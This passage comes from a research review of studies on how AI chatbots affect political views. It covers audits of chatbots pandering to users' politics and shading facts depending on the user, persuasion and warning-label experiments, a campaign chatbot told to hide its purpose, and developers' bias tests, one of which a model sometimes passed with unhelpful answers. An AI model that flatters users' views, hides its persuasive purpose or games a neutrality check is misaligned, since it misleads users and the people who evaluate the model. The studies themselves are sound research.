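GPT-5.5 gave strong liberals a firmly liberal answer and strong conservatives a compromise. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives but in only 3% of its answers to everyone else. For the systems that usually declined to take a side, the averages come from a small and possibly unusual set of answers. An answer that explains both sides may be more useful to a voter than the system's opinion, so declining isn't necessarily a fault.

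The systems were firmer about facts. All six condemned Nazism whatever the user had said. On climate change, only Grok shifted substantially toward skeptics. Its agreement with the scientific consensus fell from 9.64 out of 10 when it knew nothing about the user to 6.78 with strong skeptics. Gemma kept to the consensus when it took a position, but it took none in nearly half of its answers to skeptics.

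*AI Pandering* (2026) is less reassuring about facts. In its audit, language models played users with various political outlooks and talked with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts and recommended different news sources depending on the user.

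These results probably differ from CITP's because the systems had different amounts of information about users' views. Timoneda's users gave their opinion on a topic over several messages just before asking about it, whereas ChatGPT had only what CITP's participants had mentioned in the past, which may often have had nothing to do with politics. Scripted conversations show how much an assistant's answers change when a user makes her views obvious. CITP's audit is a better guide to what people with ordinary accounts receive, at least when they ask the researchers' questions.

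Any such finding may also go out of date quickly. Grok 3, which Timoneda tested in February 2026, followed both liberals and conservatives on abortion when it answered. By July, Grok 4.3 followed only conservatives.

### Whether everyone gets the same opinion

The opposite worry is that assistants will make people think too much alike. The historian Stephen Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, compares them to the few broadcasters that once gave most Americans their news. He argues that models tend toward the conventional answer because they learn to produce likely text. This could moderate political conflict, but it could also produce groupthink and hide minority views.

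*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that models share opinions. Before Sweden's national election of September 2026, the researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks, such as opinion pieces and speeches, on each of 107 political proposals, and collected 148,302 responses. Some requests told the model to argue for or against a proposal, and others gave no explicit direction. When given no direction, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions. GPT differed mainly by writing neutral text, which made up most of its responses on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok was more conservative on migration, crime and gender.

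The researchers found no clear preference for any party. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's main center-left party, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. The scoring may also have favored the Social Democrats. Bruinsma and colleagues coded the parties' positions as −2, −1, 1 or 2, so a model that wrote only neutral text would score 0 on everything and look closest to whichever party had the mildest positions.

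Some of the requests also favored one side, such as the paper's example "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro". This may be why no model opposed any proposal in most of its responses to such requests, and it makes the models' own leanings harder to identify. The models also had no history with a user. Bruinsma describes including such history as a next step for the research in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

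Similar answers from assistants don't necessarily give people similar opinions. The best evidence that they might is Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which talking with an assistant made people's choices more alike. But people who leaned in opposite directions moved toward each other by nearly equal amounts, so the assistant didn't push everyone to one side, and about four-fifths of the gap remained. Where there was a correct answer, some of the convergence was probably due to people making fewer mistakes.

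The two fears are compatible, because an assistant can flatter each user while giving all of them some of the same neglected arguments. Neither fear has much support so far for political opinions that people already hold. Audits clearly show that assistants adapt to users, but standard models neither hardened nor softened attitudes in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues. The fear of uniformity seems more justified for new or obscure issues, where people have few arguments of their own and several popular models may give the same answer. Differences between assistants could limit this uniformity, but could also divide people again if conservatives prefer Grok and liberals prefer its competitors.

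These experiments mostly tested brief conversations. A small slant repeated over years might matter more, particularly if the assistant keeps learning about the user. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did. This is mildly reassuring, but frequent users differ from other people in many ways, and the study measured their response to a short chat, not the effect of their past use.

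### What this implies for the perception gap

The experiments measured people's own choices and attitudes, and the audits measured what assistants wrote. None of these studies compared what partisans think the other party's supporters believe with what those supporters say in surveys.

Conlon and Schwardmann came closest to measuring how everyday assistants affect perceptions of other partisans. After each decision, they asked participants what share of the others had chosen above a certain level, and offered a bonus for a guess within five percentage points of the correct answer. After talking with the ordinary chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions gave guesses that were 0.11 standard deviations closer together. An assistant can therefore change what people think about others without being told to correct their beliefs. But the guesses were about fellow participants, not members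 of an opposing party, and guesses can become more similar without becoming more accurate.

An assistant may be able to change partisans' beliefs about the other party more easily than their political opinions. Most partisans know the arguments about abortion, but few have seen a survey of what their opponents think about it. In the panel by Dias, Aarslew and colleagues, people's beliefs about the other side shifted a good deal from one survey to the next. In this respect, such beliefs are more like the unfamiliar decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment than the political issues Rathje and colleagues studied.

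Perceptions that are easier to change could also be easier to make worse. The share of Republicans who hold a given view is a factual matter, but an assistant might not answer questions about it as firmly as most of Timoneda's systems answered questions about climate change. Party surveys are much more obscure than climate change, which is one of the best-known conclusions in science. A Democrat who asks why Republicans are so extreme may get an answer that accepts her premise. The problem would remain even if assistants gave everyone the same answers, because the six models that Jeoung and colleagues tested all exaggerated the parties' positions more than people did. If popular assistants share an exaggerated picture of each party, people who rely on them could come to agree on that inaccurate picture.

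CITP's method could test this with little change. Researchers could ask ChatGPT, through people's own accounts, what share of each party supports a policy, with memory on and off, and compare the answers with surveys. They could also ask the users for their own estimates before and after they read the answers, to see whether everyday use narrows or widens the perception gap.

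## Whether correction can be offered without steering

To correct people's beliefs about the other party, a chatbot needs a measure of what that party is really like. Different measures produce different results, so whoever builds the chatbot has to choose one. The builder must also decide how openly to state the chatbot's aim. Partisans who think a chatbot favors the other side are harder to convince, and a warning that protects people from manipulation might also make them resist accurate corrections.

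### Voters or legislators

The claim that the other side is more moderate than people think can be true of a party's voters but not of its politicians. In an April 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 70% of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents favored background checks for private gun sales and sales at gun shows, as did 92% of Democrats. A month earlier, the House of Representatives had voted on a bill requiring background checks for most private sales. Of the 210 Republicans who voted, eight (4%) supported it, compared with 219 of 220 Democrats.

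Suppose a Democrat guesses that 40% of Republicans favor these checks. Her guess is 30 points too low for Republican voters and 36 points too high for House Republicans. A chatbot that gives her only the survey figure will correctly tell her that she underestimated Republican voters, but may leave her with the wrong idea of what a Republican majority would do. If it gives her only the House vote, she may come to think worse of Republican voters than they deserve. Both figures are accurate, so a developer could steer her in either direction by choosing which one the chatbot gives her.

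Neither the survey nor the House vote shows conclusively what Republicans think. Legislators may accept the principle of background checks but object to a particular bill. Survey answers can also overstate how many people would vote for a policy. Maine's voters rejected a similar measure in a 2016 referendum, when national polls showed overwhelming support for the idea. Activists are a separate group, and neither figure measures their views.

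The right benchmark depends on what the user wants to know. Surveys of voters suit someone wondering whether she could get along with a Republican coworker, while politicians' voting records suit someone deciding whom to elect. The chatbot should name the group it is describing and give figures for both voters and politicians when the question could mean either. People may not make this distinction themselves, as the guesses collected by Pasek and colleagues suggest, so a correction about voters could easily change what they believe about politicians too.

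### When people think the chatbot belongs to the other side

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how people respond to correction from a chatbot they have reason to distrust. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed one of these misconceptions with ChatGPT, which had instructions to persuade them of the view most economists hold and not to invent evidence.

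Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favored the other party's views. A stronger version added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help reelect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. The statements about Altman were true, so accurate facts were enough to make OpenAI look hostile to either party.

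The stronger message reduced the chatbot's effect by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). Among people who read the message, agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.20 points among people who saw no message. Of those who read it, 22% abandoned the misconception completely, compared with 34% of those who didn't. People who had read the message wrote and argued more, but they were no more dismissive.

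Most of the correction remained, which is fairly encouraging for anyone who hopes to reach distrustful partisans. The message did not weaken it significantly more among strong partisans or people especially hostile to the other party. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found something similar in *Just the Facts* when they combined three experiments in which chatbots argued against conspiracy theories. People with low trust in AI (one standard deviation below the average) still reduced their belief by 10.7 points out of 100 relative to a control group, although people with more trust changed their minds more.

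But these participants were paid to finish the conversation. Outside an experiment, the most distrustful people can avoid the chatbot. The message about Altman also made participants less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again. Republicans who saw no message were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, so a correction tool built on it might reach fewer of them. DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested beliefs about economics. A chatbot that seems to side with Democrats might have more trouble convincing Republicans that Democrats are reasonable, because the claim would look self-serving.

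One possible solution is a chatbot that seems to share the user's politics. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had 705 Americans check political headlines with chatbots that drew on either left-wing or right-wing news sources. The chatbots changed people's trust in the headlines even when user and chatbot differed politically. A chatbot's perceived politics mattered only for true headlines that were politically distant from the user, which gained less trust when the chatbot seemed distant too. Some partisans would probably also dislike hearing that their opponents are milder than expected, so a chatbot from their own side might help. However, participants also followed the chatbots' wrong verdicts, so winning people's trust is useful only if the information is right.

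### Whether warnings weaken good corrections too

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026) reports two experiments on a short warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. The 3,208 American participants then talked with a model that tried to change their views on housing policy or one of 15 other political questions.

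The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%. When the researchers combined the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was about two points on a 100-point scale. The warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI. In the second experiment, the researchers also told people which way the model would argue, but this made no detectable further difference. The warning may have prevented more than 48% of the change caused by the model's arguments. The model nearly always argued against people's initial answers, and as in Walter's second trial, some movement away from those answers was likely even without arguments. A warning can't prevent that movement.

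These experiments don't establish whether the warning is selective, because the model argued about questions on which both sides have reasonable arguments, and the researchers did not test whether the same warning would weaken the correction of a factual error. People still trusted AI in general, but this is only weak evidence that the warning is selective, because people can trust AI as much as before and still reject a correction in a particular conversation.

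The table gives some indirect evidence from other experiments, in which researchers told people something about the chatbot beforehand. Each change is relative to a group that received no such message, and figures in parentheses are not statistically significant.

| Study | What people were told | What the chatbot did | Change in its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI may be biased, with no direction given | Corrected economic misconceptions | (−2%) |
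| DiGiuseppe and Robison | It is biased against your party (stronger version) | Corrected economic misconceptions | −28% |
| Costello and colleagues | It will try to change your mind | Argued against conspiracy theories | (−17%) |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI can manipulate and select information | Argued against political views | −48% |

The general notice about bias had almost no effect on economic corrections, and the margin of error rules out a loss of more than about 17%. Announcing the chatbot's aim had no clear effect on conspiracy beliefs, although that experiment could detect only large differences. Costello and colleagues estimate at least a 97% probability that the chatbot kept half or more of its effect.

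A warning that names no party therefore probably doesn't halve the effect of an accurate correction, although it does halve the effect of political persuasion. This may be because people who become more critical still find good evidence convincing. But the warnings were also worded differently, and Orchinik and Rand's was the most explicit about manipulation. To settle the question, researchers would have to give the same warning to people talking with accurate and misleading chatbots and compare how much it reduces each chatbot's effect.

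Warnings don't always protect people. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that detailed labels changed what users thought of an overly agreeable chatbot but did not reliably make them less susceptible to its advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers warned shoppers that a chatbot would promote some products and labeled those products "Sponsored", but this did not make the persuasion apparent to them. The shoppers may have noticed the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments.

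### Stating the purpose

A European Union rule that took effect on August 2, 2026 requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI. In the week before, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this kind of disclosure on 1,500 British adults for *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. A chatbot arguing for a policy on behalf of a campaign moved people's opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying it as AI. The small difference isn't surprising, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked with an AI.

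A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's purpose and instructions, and their opinions moved by only 6.3 points. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Disclosure can evidently protect people when they learn something new from it.

The disclosure revealed both the chatbot's purpose and the campaign's instruction to hide it, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could not separate the effects of the two. The instruction would make most people suspicious, but an honest correction tool would have no such instruction to reveal. The study therefore doesn't show whether developers would make such a tool less effective by disclosing its purpose.

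In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, the same researchers (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and Britain how they would feel about being contacted by a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. Participants read about outreach by a human or an AI that aimed either to inform or to persuade. The table shows the differences on seven-point scales, with figures that are not statistically significant in parentheses.

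| Reaction | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) | AI instead of a human (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Sees a threat to personal freedom | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Finds the outreach acceptable | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Thinks worse of the organization | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |
| Is willing to take part | (−0.18) / −0.23 | (+0.02) / (−0.03) |

People disapproved of AI outreach but were no less willing to take part in it. In the United States, those who felt colder toward people with opposing opinions objected more to AI, which is a problem for tools meant to reach hostile partisans. But participants only imagined the encounter and might react differently to a real one, especially with an organization that isn't campaigning against them.

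These results favor a chatbot that informs people instead of trying to persuade them, and such a chatbot may be nearly as effective. In one version of their experiment, Costello and colleagues told the chatbot to inform people about their conspiracy theory without trying to persuade them. Belief fell by 11.6 points, compared with 10.9 when the chatbot was told to persuade. A chatbot told to persuade without facts or reasoning reduced belief by only 3.8 points. If beliefs about the other party respond the same way, a developer could correct them by having a chatbot present the survey figures, without telling it to change minds.

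### Consent, sources and equal treatment

Asking for consent addresses the most obvious objection to steering, which is that the user hasn't agreed to it. A chatbot could ask a user to guess what share of Republicans support a policy, then offer to show her the survey result. But agreeing to see the result doesn't mean agreeing to have her own view of the policy moderated, so the chatbot should ask separately before arguing about the policy.

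Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* may be right to take Hruschka and Appel's results as a sign that beneficial influence doesn't require deception, since their participants knew they were talking with an AI. But people can know that a chatbot is an AI without knowing what its developer wants them to believe, so knowing it is an AI is not the same as consenting to be influenced.

Citing surveys lets users check what a chatbot says, but few may do so. He and colleagues designed their chatbots to cite at least three sources, which they nearly always did, yet people still followed the chatbots' mistakes. A citation would be more useful if the chatbot's answer also gave the survey's date, the wording of the question and the group surveyed. A user who reads that 70% of "Republican voters surveyed in 2021" support background checks is less likely to apply the figure to Congress today.

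Equal treatment should mean applying the same rules to both parties, even if one side receives larger corrections. Lira Luttges and colleagues found that Democrats misjudged Republicans' environmental attitudes far more than Republicans misjudged Democrats'. Correcting both by the same amount would mislead one side or leave the other with most of its error. But a tool that covered only this subject would mostly tell Democrats that Republicans are better than they think, and could look like Republican propaganda. Developers can reduce that suspicion by publishing a rule for choosing subjects before they know which party it will favor.

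Users can't verify most of this themselves. A stated purpose is only as reliable as the company that writes it, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such statements to be legally binding and open to audit. To audit a correction chatbot, outsiders would need to see its instructions, its survey data and a sample of its real conversations with supporters of both parties.

Auditors could check shorter exchanges more easily. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, a single message tailored to the participant's conspiracy theory reduced belief in it by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a conversation about something else. Some developers might reasonably accept a slightly weaker effect to allow closer supervision.

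### What developers' neutrality tests measure

The largest AI companies already test their models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from liberal, conservative and neutral perspectives. A model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political slant, expressing political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing to answer without good reason. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of bias. But most questions people ask ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics, so this figure reveals little about how it answers political ones. The test also excluded answers that rely on web search, though questions about recent survey results often require it.

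Anthropic tests models with paired requests from opposing sides, such as one for an argument in favor of Democratic healthcare policy and another for the Republican equivalent. It checks whether the model is equally helpful to both, whether it mentions opposing views and whether it refuses either request. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results for 1,350 pairs of prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026), two newer Claude models scored 95% and 96%, and the company said it was working with three outside organizations on a broader review.

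A Claude model graded the answers in the 2025 test, so it could have favored Claude models. It scored two competitors slightly higher than Claude, however, and in a check it agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the even-handedness judgments. But two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The test covered only single answers to short prompts, mostly about American politics, so it could miss a slant that develops over a conversation.

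None of these scores measures how accurately a model describes each party's supporters. A model could greatly exaggerate support for political violence among both Democrats and Republicans and still be perfectly even-handed. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views "in ways that side would recognize and support", which should discourage hostile stereotypes. But a good description of an argument doesn't show how many people accept it. Republicans might recognize an account of the case against background checks as fair even though most of them favor the checks.

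Anthropic has also trained Claude on the principle that it is not Claude's place "to push humans to challenge their perspectives". This limits steering but could also discourage Claude from questioning a user's false picture of the other party. Under the company's policy, Claude should be factually accurate on every topic, so it should be allowed to correct a wrong figure. Questions that imply something false about opponents without stating a figure are harder. OpenAI's test includes such questions, such as why conservatives "weaponize" family values, but it grades answers on their slant, not on whether they describe conservatives accurately.

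*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the companies for leaving people out of their tests. The researchers propose that the most neutral answer is one that both sides approve of equally, provided no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 contested issues. Answers with a paragraph for each side came closest to this ideal, averaging 0.68 approval from the conservative side and 0.69 from the liberal side on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models' ordinary answers appealed more to liberals. GPT-5.4's averaged 0.60 from conservatives and 0.72 from liberals, while Grok's were nearly balanced but less popular overall.

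This is encouraging for anyone building a chatbot that both parties can trust, since people don't seem to insist on hearing only their own side. But Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions about values, and approval is a poor test of accuracy on factual questions. Both parties might approve of an answer that plays down their own extremists, and might dislike an accurate account of their opponents. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side, and the researchers attribute drops of this size to people objecting to any inclusion of the other side.
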